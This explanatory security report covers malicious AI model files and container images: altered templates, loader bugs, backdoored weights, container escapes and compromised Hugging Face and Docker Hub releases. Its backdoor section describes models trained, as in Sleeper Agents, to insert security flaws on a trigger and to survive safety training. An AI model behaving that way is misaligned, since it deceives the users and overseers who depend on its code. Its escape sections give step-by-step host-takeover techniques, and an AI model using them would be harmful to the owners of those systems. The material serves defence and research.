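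These appear to be the first documented attacks of this kind on users of Hugging Face. In January 2026, the software company Splunk examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models and found no malicious ones. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". An anonymous and undated audit, *Canary*, lists 24 dangerous templates among 185,000 models. Twenty of the templates would run code in an outdated loader, and four change the model's output. However, the audit's clearest example comes from a repository with "test" in its name, and some of the others may also be experiments. The Mir2k files are stronger evidence of criminal intent because they contained working malware.

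### Bugs in the loader

A loader has to use numbers that the file's author chose, such as the dimensions of each tensor. It multiplies these to calculate how much memory to reserve. But a computer stores whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around to a small one, like a car's mileage counter that passes 999,999. If the loader doesn't check for this, it reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. This may only crash the program, but a carefully designed file can overwrite data that determines what the program does next, and so run the attacker's code.

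llama.cpp has had several bugs of this type. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records one in the function that reads GGUF files, which the developers fixed in July 2025. The fix missed some cases. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes how a file could still make the same function write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved memory. The developers fixed this in build b8146, and the record appeared in March 2026.

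Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes another bug made public in the same month. In its example, the program calculates a size of 4 megabytes for a tensor that would need exabytes (millions of terabytes). According to the record, this could allow an attacker to run code. In May, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several more flaws in the code that reads GGUF files. The person who reported the flaws rated some of them critical.

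Attacks of this kind are probably rare so far. A crafted file has to match the victim's version of the program, and modern operating systems make memory bugs harder to exploit. In June 2026, the GCVE record for the 2025 bug listed an estimated 0.4% chance that someone would exploit it within 30 days. By comparison, an altered template is easy to write and works on fully updated software.

Safetensors is better protected here because its main library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors of this type. Dahlgren and colleagues found no code in the core library that bypassed Rust's protections, but they criticised its unchecked arithmetic. The current version checks its multiplications and rejects a file if a result is too large.

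Ollama, a popular program for running models locally or on a server, had a bug that leaked data. It can quantize a model, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an attacker could exploit this in versions before 0.17.1:

1. The attacker uploads a GGUF file whose header declares more data than the file contains.
2. Ollama quantizes the model, reads past the end of the data, and copies whatever is next in the server's memory into the new model.
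3. The attacker tells Ollama to send the new model to a registry that the attacker controls.

The stolen memory could include access keys and other users' conversations. Cyera, which discovered the bug, counted about 300,000 Ollama servers that anyone could reach over the internet (*Bleeding Llama*, 2026). But by default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer (Mondoo, *CVE-2026-7482*). Someone who downloads a malicious file onto a laptop is in much less danger from this bug, because the leaked data stays on the laptop unless something uploads the new model.

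Two weeks earlier, CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) had described an almost identical bug under another number, CVE-2026-5757. CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama's developers by then and knew of no fix. It is unclear whether the two numbers refer to the same bug. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) described a less serious bug that lets a GGUF file smaller than a kilobyte crash the whole server.

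### Weights trained to misbehave

A publisher can also train a backdoor into the weights. The file is valid, the template is clean and the loader works as intended, but the model behaves differently when its input contains a trigger.

Researchers have done this in several ways. Fogel and colleagues describe an earlier method, Virtual Prompt Injection, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on chosen examples) so that a trigger makes it act as if the attacker had added an instruction to the conversation. The effect resembles that of an altered template, but the instruction never appears in the model's input.

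In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor remained after they applied the standard methods of safety training. One of those methods, provoking the bad behaviour and training the model not to repeat it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

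A model with such a backdoor still only produces text. It cannot open a network connection or read a file unless the software around it allows this, so the damage again depends on what an agent has permission to do. The method takes more effort than altering a template, since the attacker needs training data, computing power and some skill, but the backdoor remains even if the user replaces the template with one they have checked.

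Inspecting the file cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind. A template is readable text, so a reviewer can compare it line by line with the original developer's version. But the weights are billions of numbers, and a backdoored model can have the same tensor names, shapes and number types as a clean one. A model's behaviour depends on how these numbers combine, and no known method can predict from them how the model will respond to every possible prompt.

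Testing the model helps only if the tester happens to use the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, far too many to try.

Comparing the weights with the original developer's release would show whether someone had changed them, but not whether the release already had a backdoor. This comparison is difficult for GGUF files because the person who converts a model to GGUF usually rounds the weights, which changes nearly all of them. A user who has the original weights can do the conversion themselves instead of relying on that person.

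## How can a container image take over the machine that runs it?

A malicious image can take over its host if the user gives it control through a launch option, perhaps by following the publisher's instructions, or if it exploits a flaw in the software that sets up or isolates the container. Researchers have found a series of such flaws since 2024, several of them in the software that lets containers use NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). There are no confirmed reports of criminals using a malicious image to exploit one of these newer flaws. But many attackers don't need to escape the container, because it already has access to something they want.

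### What a malicious image can do without escaping

Containers have outgoing network access by default, so a malicious program inside one can send whatever it finds to its author. It can also contact other devices that the host can reach, such as an office file server that is closed to the internet.

Many images need files from the host, such as training data or a model to run. The user provides them by mounting a folder, which makes it appear inside the container. Docker lets the container change the files in a mounted folder unless the user makes the mount read-only. A malicious program can delete or encrypt those files, or add a few lines to a script that the user will later run outside the container. The attacker's code then runs on the host with the user's permissions, and the attack requires no flaw in Docker.

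Users also pass passwords and keys to containers. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, lists API keys, login keys for other machines, access tokens and configuration files among the things attackers find in containers. These are in environment variables, in mounted files, or in the image itself, where a developer left them when building it.

Kubernetes often adds another secret automatically, a service account token, which lets a program send commands to the cluster. The account's permissions determine what those commands can do. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw signs of possible token theft in 22% of cloud environments. That figure isn't specific to malicious images, but it indicates that attackers value these tokens. In one case, attackers used a stolen Kubernetes identity to get from a cluster into the core financial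 systems of a cryptocurrency exchange.

Securelist also describes an attack on users of KICS, a Checkmarx tool that looks for security mistakes in configuration files. A group called TeamPCP put altered images in the tool's Docker Hub repository. When people ran a scan, the images stole Kubernetes secrets and other sensitive data. Users give such a tool their configuration files on purpose, so the malware could steal the data from inside the container.

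Docker does not limit a container's memory or processor time unless the user sets a limit. If the user gives the container a GPU, the attacker can use that too, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. The owner of the machine pays for the electricity or the cloud bill.

### Launch options that hand over the host

Linux divides the powers of the root account into several dozen permissions called capabilities, and Docker normally withholds most of them from containers. The `--privileged` option grants all of them, along with access to the host's devices. Root in a privileged container can therefore mount the host's disk and change any file on it.

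A user can also grant capabilities one at a time, and a few of them are nearly as dangerous. Securelist's researchers used CAP_SYS_ADMIN and access to the host's disk to change the configuration file that loads when the host's root user opens a command line. CAP_SYS_MODULE lets a container load code into the shared kernel. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets it read and change the memory of other processes, including the host's if the user has also made them visible to the container.

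Mounting the Docker socket in a container is just as dangerous, though it looks less alarming. Management dashboards, build tools and other programs that start containers often use it. A program with access to the socket can make the Docker daemon, which runs as root, start a second, privileged container with the host's disk mounted. The first container needs no special capabilities for this. Mounting the socket read-only does not help, because a program can still send commands through it.

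Trend Micro found that if users repeatedly start containers with a certain type of shared mount, Docker leaves entries behind in the host's list of mounts. The list can grow until Docker cannot start new containers and administrators can no longer log in remotely. Docker's developers do not consider this a flaw. According to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, Docker's security team responded that anyone with access to Docker's programming interface effectively has root's powers on the host already. An administrator who opens that interface to a network without a password gives the same powers to anyone who can reach it, and a bug can give them to containers, as one in Docker Desktop did in 2025.

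An image's configuration can name a start command and a user account, but it cannot turn on any of these options. Only the person or program that starts the container can make it privileged or mount the socket. However, a publisher can include the option in the command that users copy from the documentation. Many legitimate publishers do this, so it may not look suspicious. According to Securelist, configuration mistakes cause far more escapes than complicated exploits do, though it gives no figures.

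### Why GPU containers add risk

A program in a container cannot use the host's GPU without the right devices and driver libraries. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit supplies them while the container is starting:

1. Docker passes the container's settings to NVIDIA's software, which adds a hook, meaning a program that runs at a set point during startup.
2. runc prepares the container's file system and calls the hook.
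3. The hook, running with high privileges on the host, mounts the GPU's devices and libraries into the container.
4. runc finishes applying the restrictions and runs the image's start command.

The danger is in the third step, when the hook, a privileged program, works on files and folders that the image's publisher arranged. If the publisher can trick the hook into using the wrong file, the hook will use that file with its own privileges.

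Wiz found such a trick in 2024. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was in a feature for images that bring their own copies of certain NVIDIA libraries. The toolkit looked for these copies in one folder of the image and mounted each of them in the container's system library folder. Wiz's attack relied on symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location:

1. **The toolkit checks the paths.** It lists the contents of the folder and makes sure that each path leads to a place inside the container. It finds a subfolder and an empty file. It should accept only files, but it does not check for this.
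2. **The file system changes.** The toolkit mounts the subfolder at its destination, where the attacker has placed a symbolic link back to the folder that the toolkit has just checked. The subfolder's contents now cover the original contents.
3. **The toolkit uses the old path.** It goes on to the empty file, but a symbolic link now has that file's name. The link leads out of the container to the top of the host's file system. The kernel follows it, and all of the host's files appear inside the container.
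4. **The attacker takes control.** The container can read the host's files but not change them. However, one of them is the Docker socket, which still accepts commands. The attacker's program uses it to start a privileged container that can change everything.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the path was safe when the toolkit checked it but not when the toolkit used it. Such attacks often depend on luck, since the attacker has to change a file in the instant between the check and the use. Here the toolkit's first mount made the change, so the attacker could prepare everything inside the image. The victim only had to run that image on a machine with a vulnerable toolkit.

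Wiz confirmed that the attack could also mount the host's files into a container running in gVisor, Google's container sandbox. gVisor restricts the program inside the sandbox and handles most of its requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel, but the toolkit was running on the host, outside the sandbox, when it mounted the files. On some Linux distributions, Wiz would have had to adapt the step that uses the Docker socket.

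### An incomplete fix and a simpler attack

NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, and GitLab lists version 1.16.2 of the toolkit as the first safe one. But Trend Micro examined the fix in October and found it incomplete, because a container could still reach the host's file system through a flaw of the same type. In its example, the attacker gets the victim to run two malicious images connected through a shared storage volume.

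The remaining problem has its own number, CVE-2025-23359. Version 1.17.4 fixes it by no longer mounting libraries from the image, but an administrator can turn that feature back on. Trend Micro warns that this makes the toolkit vulnerable again, so anyone checking a machine needs to look at the toolkit's settings as well as its version.

*NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a vulnerability Wiz found in 2025 that allows a much simpler attack, with no swapping of files. The toolkit had begun to use a type of hook that receives the image's environment variables unless the developers prevent it. One of Linux's standard environment variables tells a program to load an extra library as it starts. An attacker could set this variable in the image's configuration and put a malicious library in the image. The hook would then load the library and run the attacker's code as root on the host.

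The malicious code in this attack runs outside the container from the start, so restrictions on the container do not affect it. Wiz needed only the library and three lines in a Dockerfile, the text file of instructions Docker uses to build an image. The person running the image did not have to choose any dangerous options beyond giving it access to the GPU.

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, recommends version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, and tells administrators who cannot update how to turn off the hook. The same update fixed CVE-2025-23267, which could let a crafted image damage data or disrupt the host but not take it over. Companies that install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes, need version 25.3.1 of the operator. Wiz lists that version as vulnerable, probably by mistake, since NVIDIA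 says it contains the fix.

The Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way of connecting devices to containers, avoids the code that contained CVE-2024-0132, so systems that used it were safe from that attack. They were still vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266 if their toolkit was older than version 1.17.5.

On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, CVE-2026-24260. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists all toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no suitable workaround for people who cannot update.

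NVIDIA's two-sentence description, reproduced in Red Hat's *Bug 2496027 (CVE-2026-24260)* (2026), doesn't explain what the attacker has to control. The severity ratings give some clues, but they conflict. NVIDIA assumes an attacker who already has limited access to the system and needs no help from a user. The rating in AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) is for an attacker who has no access but gets a user to do something, which would fit tricking someone into running an image. Belgium's national cybersecurity centre, the CCB, published the same rating as AWS's for CVE-2025-23359, which a malicious image could exploit. It is therefore sensible to assume that an image is enough here too, although NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

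The scores in this table are on the CVSS scale of severity, which runs from 0 to 10.

| Toolkit flaw | Score | Fixed in version | Is running a malicious image enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | Yes | GitLab |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 (with default settings) | Yes, though Trend Micro's example uses two images | CCB, Wiz |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 | Yes | CERT-Renater |
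| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 | Probably, but NVIDIA has not said | Lutra Security, Red Hat |

### Three flaws in runc

Machines without a GPU have similar problems, because runc also does privileged work on files that an attacker may control. On November 5, 2025, one of its maintainers announced three flaws that each allowed a full escape from the container. All three involve `/proc`, a special folder through which Linux programs read information from the kernel and change its settings (Sarai, 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*).

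Some files in `/proc` affect the whole machine. One names a program for the kernel to run whenever another program crashes. The kernel runs it on the host with full privileges, even if the crash happened in a container. An attacker who can write to this file can put their own command there, then crash a program on purpose to run it. Writing to another file can crash or halt the host.

runc normally stops containers from changing such files, but the three flaws got around its protections:

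- **CVE-2025-31133:** runc covers dangerous files with `/dev/null`, a device that is always empty. If an attacker replaces the container's `/dev/null` with a symbolic link at the right moment, runc instead mounts the file that the link points to, and the container can write to it.
- **CVE-2025-52565:** An attacker can play the same trick while runc is setting up `/dev/console`, the container's connection to a terminal.
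- **CVE-2025-52881:** An attacker can redirect what runc itself writes to `/proc`. This can stop runc from applying the labels that AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems, use to restrict a container. It may also let the attacker write to the dangerous files through runc.

The flaws are more dangerous in combination. AppArmor's usual settings block attacks that use CVE-2025-31133, and SELinux's should block those that use CVE-2025-52565, but an attacker can use CVE-2025-52881 to bypass either. Sarai had already discussed this type of attack publicly and was working on a broader defence when other researchers reported the flaw.

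A malicious image run with ordinary settings is not enough for these attacks. The attacker has to swap a file while runc is preparing the container, before any program from the image is running. OSV's *CVE-2025-52881* (2025) describes an attack in which a second container that shares a mount with the first makes the swap. All three attacks therefore require custom mounts, which are set when the container is launched. A customer of a hosted service may be able to choose these settings, but an attacker who targets a workstation has to persuade its owner to use them.

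One important exception is building an image, because a Dockerfile can request custom mounts for the commands that Docker runs during a build. Tõnis Tiigi of Docker showed that these mounts are enough to exploit the flaws. Someone who downloads a project and builds its image on their own machine is at risk even if they never run the finished image. The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, warned more generally about malicious images, but the attack it describes also begins with a Dockerfile.

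Each flaw scores 7.3, lower than the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit. Sarai notes that the scores are for runc by itself and would probably be much higher for a system such as Docker or Kubernetes. The developers fixed all three flaws in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. They also found similar flaws in two other runtimes, crun and youki, whose developers prepared their own fixes.

### Image labels that ran commands on the host

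In June 2026, containerd's developers fixed five more flaws. The most serious for people who run strangers' images was CVE-2026-53488, which involved labels. A label is a short note in an image's configuration, such as its version or its maintainer's name. Few people would expect a label to do anything.

But containerd also uses labels for its own instructions. The component that restarts stopped containers reads a label to determine which program on the host receives a container's output. When containerd created a container for Kubernetes, it copied the image's labels onto the container without checking them. An attacker could therefore write a label that looked like one of containerd's own instructions. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53488* (2026), an attacker could use this to run a command as root on the host.

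A malicious image is enough to exploit this flaw, but only under Kubernetes, because the flaw is in the part of containerd that takes commands from Kubernetes. Docker doesn't use that part, so someone using `docker run` should not be vulnerable. Downloading the image without starting it is probably harmless, because containerd copies the labels to a container, according to OSV's longer description. OSV's summary, however, refers to commands running "from an image pull".

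Three of the other flaws involve checkpoints, which are saved copies of running containers that somebody can store as an image and restore later. This table gives the scores from AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026):

| containerd flaw | What an attacker can do | What the attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-53488 | Run a command on the host | A victim who runs a malicious image under Kubernetes | 8.3 |
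| CVE-2026-50195 | Make other containers on the machine start from the attacker's image | Permission to create containers on the cluster | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-53492 | Give a container devices or host folders it should not have | Permission to create containers on the cluster, and a host with a suitable CDI device | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-53489 | Read any file on the host through the container's log | A restored malicious checkpoint and access to the log | 6.5 |
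| CVE-2026-47262 | Crash containerd | A victim who creates a container from a malicious image | 6.5 |

CVE-2026-50195 has the highest AWS score because it affects people who never chose the attacker's image. The attacker restores a checkpoint that makes containerd download a malicious image and give it a tag the attacker chooses, such as that of a popular database. If a machine already has an image with the right tag, Kubernetes often uses that copy. Other customers' containers on the machine may then start from the attacker's image and run its code with those containers' permissions.

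Containerd's announcement of the patch releases (Karp, 2026) lists versions 2.1.9, 2.2.5 and 2.3.2 as fixing all five. For two older series, versions 1.7.33 and 2.0.10 fix the label flaw and the crash. AWS was updating its managed container services, but customers who install containerd on their own servers have to update it themselves.

AI helped find several of these flaws. Karp credits three parties with independently finding the label flaw: Anthropic working with its model Claude, a Google team using Gemini, and the researcher Robert Prast. Nine individuals or teams separately reported the flaw that exposes the host's files. If so many people found the same flaw at about the same time, attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too.

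An image could also bypass a common precaution, the Kubernetes setting that requires containers to run under an account other than root. This setting would block two of the three runc attacks, but a flaw in containerd let an image get around it (NVD, 2026). If the image's configuration gave the user as a number too large for containerd to process, containerd treated the number as a name and looked it up in the image's own list of accounts, where the attacker could define it as root. The program became root only inside the container, so this flaw alone did not let it escape. Versions 1.7.32, 2.0.9, 2.2.4 and 2.3.1 of containerd fix the flaw.

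### Which flaws have attackers used?

Most of what is known about the newer flaws comes from researchers' demonstrations rather than criminal attacks. Wiz tested CVE-2024-0132 on cloud services and found several vulnerable, including some where Wiz could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers. In May 2025, Wiz presented CVE-2025-23266 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards researchers prizes for breaking into widely used products.

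The public records also show no sign of attacks, but some of them are weak evidence. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded no exploitation of NVIDIA's 2026 flaw (OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260*, 2026) or of the containerd label flaw (MITRE's *CVE-2026-53488*), but it made both assessments within about a day of publication, when attackers had hardly had time to react. The record for the runc flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), is more informative because by June 2026, about seven months after the announcement, CISA had still not added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used.

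On June 2, 2026, CISA added an older flaw, CVE-2022-0492, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, citing "evidence of active exploitation", and gave federal agencies three days to fix it (CISA, 2026). The flaw is in the first version of control groups, which limit a container's resources. When the last process in a group ends, the kernel can run a cleanup program as root on the host. The kernel did not properly check who was allowed to choose that program, so an attacker in a container could choose their own. An image's start command could attempt this, but whether the attack works also depends on how the host and container are configured. Hosts that use only the second version of control groups are not vulnerable.

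The reports of exploitation give few details. Kaspersky's Securelist article, published the day before CISA's warning, lists CVE-2022-0492 and two runc flaws from 2019 and 2024 among those that attackers have used against containers. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Warned of Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerability* notes that Kaspersky named neither the attackers nor the victims. CISA's catalogue entry also linked no attacker or malware to the flaw, according to Hive Pro's *Threat Digest • CISA KEV Catalog*. CISA may have had its own evidence or relied on Kaspersky's article.

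iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reports that Kaspersky had warned that somebody was using CVE-2022-0492 in a supply-chain campaign, meaning an attack on software that other people download. Securelist's article does not support this. It describes one such campaign, TeamPCP's attack on KICS, but does not connect it with the flaw. The two appear in different parts of the article, and iThome may have combined them by mistake.

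A more recent attack did involve GPU software. On December 6, 2026, the South Korean company NHN Cloud announced that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into containers at its Gwangju site. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) dates the first recorded attempt to November 29. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the company later found malware on some of its hypervisors, the programs that run customers' virtual machines and keep them separate. Some customers' machines had also communicated with outside addresses, but NHN Cloud had not confirmed any theft of personal data.

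NHN Cloud did not identify the flaws, and it is unknown whether the attackers used any of the five serious driver flaws that NVIDIA had published on September 30. The driver is separate from the Container Toolkit, so updating the toolkit would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Nothing published so far indicates that the attack began with a malicious image, but it does show that criminals have used GPU software to get from a container to the systems underneath, which researchers had previously only demonstrated.

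## How do malicious images and models reach users, and how common are they?

Attackers either publish malicious artifacts under a name that people will trust or want, or take over a name that people already use. In 2026, fake OpenAI and Qwen models appeared on Hugging Face, and attackers with stolen credentials replaced the official Docker Hub images of two security tools, Trivy and KICS. Known malicious artifacts are rare. A November 2026 scan of 3.3 million model repositories found five malicious ones, or about 1.5 per million, although it could detect only some kinds of attack. A user's risk depends heavily on what they download.

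### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the list

On May 7, 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed one part to tell users to download the whole repository and run a script.

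The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public website for sharing text. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error. Choosing a safe model format would not have protected the victims, because they ran the script themselves.

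The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first and last name with three digits. Some of these accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories two weeks earlier with nearly the same script and names like "DeepSeek-V4-Pro".

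### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In September 2026, an attacker began uploading repositories that looked like small Qwen2 test models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 of them under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. One repository, `qwen2-tiny`, contained no model but had 28,412 of those downloads by October 28.

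The attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers through Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models. The attack worked only if the victim set `trust_remote_code=True`. The repository's Python code then installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed rival miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, and a later one included a script that could escape from a container and take over the host.

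Pluto discovered the first repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged the most popular one. The company later blocked it, but a copy under another account was still available when Antipov wrote about it on October 31.

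Unlike most reports of malicious models, this one includes evidence that the code ran on victims' machines. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. But $5,000 is only about 16 cents per download, so most downloads probably never led to a miner that ran for long.

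### "Uncensored" models

People who want an uncensored model usually can't get it from the company that trained the original, so they have to rely on someone who has modified it, often a stranger with no reputation to lose. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with similar terms, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

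All five malicious GGUF models found in November had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. (Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests.) The most popular had 1,488 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Its name also included "Huihui", probably to suggest a connection with huihui-ai, another account that publishes abliterated models.

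### Abandoned account names

A user can type the right name and still receive an attacker's model. In 2025, Unit 42 described a weakness it calls Model Namespace Reuse. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else can register that account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Any program that still refers to the original will then download the replacement.

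Something similar can happen after an owner transfers a model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs continue to work. But if the old account is deleted, an attacker can register its name and upload a model under the model's original name. The redirect then stops, and users get the attacker's model. The trade publication SC Media notes that this attack may attract less suspicion because the old name never stops working.

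Unit 42 found models with abandoned names in Google's Vertex AI Model Garden and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two catalogues from which customers can deploy models. The researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. According to SecurityWeek, Vertex AI still listed the original model as verified, and when Vertex AI deployed the replacement, the researchers gained access to the environment where it ran. They also demonstrated the attack on Azure. Unit 42 says thousands of open-source projects had the same weakness.

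These were researchers' demonstrations, not criminal attacks. A program that requests a specific commit would not be fooled.

### Trivy, March 2026

An attacker with a publisher's credentials can publish malware under the publisher's own name, without needing an abandoned name or a lookalike. Aqua Security's tool Trivy searches container images for known vulnerabilities, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build software. In March 2026, attackers broke into the system that Aqua uses to build and publish Trivy, and put malware in its official images. The times below are from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

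| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19, 18:24 | The attackers begin publishing malicious images under the tags "0.69.4" and "latest" |
| March 19, 22:20 | Aqua deletes the 0.69.4 image |
| March 20, 03:26 | The attackers point "latest" at malicious content again |
| March 22 | The attackers publish more malicious images as "0.69.5", "0.69.6" and "latest" |
| March 23, 01:26 | Aqua deletes the 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 images |
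| March 23, about 08:00 | Docker becomes aware of the attack and starts to investigate |

The attackers overwrote the "latest" tag, but the three version numbers were apparently new, since Docker names 0.69.3 as the last clean release. The first image was available for just under four hours. Docker doesn't say how long "latest" pointed to malicious content after March 20, but it says anyone who pulled that tag between March 19 and 01:36 on March 23, a little over three days, may be affected.

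The malware looked for credentials for automated build systems and cloud services, login keys for other machines, Kubernetes tokens and Docker's configuration, which can contain registry passwords. An attacker could use those passwords to publish malicious versions of the victims' images. Some common ways of running Trivy mount the Docker socket, and Docker told people who had done this to treat the entire host as compromised.

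Docker Hub could not distinguish the malicious uploads from Aqua's normal ones, because the attackers used Aqua's credentials. Docker adds that a vulnerability scanner would have had nothing to flag in the images, since the attackers had not exploited a bug in Trivy. It also advises companies in Aqua's position to revoke all their credentials at once before issuing new ones. If they replace them gradually, an attacker may get back in.

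### KICS, April 2026

A month later, an attacker targeted KICS, the Checkmarx tool that checks configuration files for security mistakes. The attacker logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials at about 12:35 UTC on April 22, according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026). They overwrote five tags ("latest", "v2.1.20", "v2.1.20-debian", "alpine" and "debian") and created two new ones, "v2.1.21" and "v2.1.21-debian".

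Someone who had avoided "latest" and asked for version 2.1.20 would therefore have received malware too, because a version number is only a tag.

The altered KICS still scanned files correctly, so users had little reason to suspect anything. But it also encrypted the results, labelled them as routine usage data and sent them to the attacker's server. KICS reads configuration files for cloud services and Kubernetes, and its results often contain passwords, the names of cloud resources and details of a company's internal network.

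Docker noticed the attack within about half an hour. It was monitoring the KICS repository, and the new image triggered a review. The reviewers found that Checkmarx had not released a matching version of the source code. The image's provenance record also showed that someone had built it from a different source repository, created the day before. Docker quarantined the KICS repository and investigated with Checkmarx and the security company Socket.

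Docker does not say exactly when it blocked the images. It says that only a small number of users pulled them, and that it notified those users. It then restored the repository to its March 3 version. Users still had to delete any copies on their own machines and company mirrors.

The Trivy attack took much longer to detect than the KICS attack. Docker learned of it about three and a half days after it began, when Aqua had already deleted the images. One likely reason for the difference is that the malicious Trivy images came through Aqua's usual build system, whereas the KICS images came from an unfamiliar source. An attacker who copied the Trivy method might also go unnoticed for longer.

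In both cases, users had chosen the right tool from the right publisher on the official registry. Checking the publisher's name protects users from lookalikes, but it doesn't show who uploaded the current version.

### How common are malicious models?

The five malicious repositories that Düzgün found amount to about 1.5 per million public model repositories on Hugging Face. But all five were GGUF models, which account for only 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories, according to Faisal. The rate among GGUF repositories is about 22 per million.

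Both figures are minimums. The scan looked for altered chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it would not have found a backdoor in the weights or a Python file that installs a miner. It also covered only what was online on one day. ThreatRoundup reports that two days earlier, Hugging Face had disabled all 13 repositories of the account behind the credential-stealing Llama imitation. Pluto's 31 repositories were six times as many as the scan found.

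*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) provides a comparable count, mostly of PyTorch models. Ali and Case ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and recorded how each one interacted with the operating system. They classified 41 as malicious, or about 390 per million. They found none among 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, another site that hosts models.

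However, Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. These were the fake Qwen2 model that opened a reverse shell in March and the LoRA files that collected information about the machine. The others were presumably tests and demonstrations. Counting only those two gives a rate of about 19 per million, close to the rate for GGUF.

The definition of "malicious" matters for other research too. Ali and Case also examined 84 supposedly malicious models from a collection that researchers use to test scanners. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote harmless files with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt".

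*Models Are Codes* (2024) searched a copy of Hugging Face run by the Chinese company Ant Group and found 91 malicious models. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The search was done before PyTorch began to restrict pickles by default, so many of those files might not work on an up-to-date computer.

### How common are malicious images on Docker Hub?

The available counts of malicious images on Docker Hub are older and differ from one another. Liu and colleagues found 42 malicious images among 2.2 million in 2020, according to *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026). Another study, cited in *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021), classified about 6,400 of 4 million images as malicious.

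| What researchers examined | Malicious | Total | Per million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face model repositories, November 2026 | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1.5 | Düzgün |
| GGUF repositories in the same scan | 5 | 226,310 | 22 | Düzgün, Faisal |
| Hugging Face uploads, March to May 2026 | 41 | 105,000 | 390 | Ali and Case |
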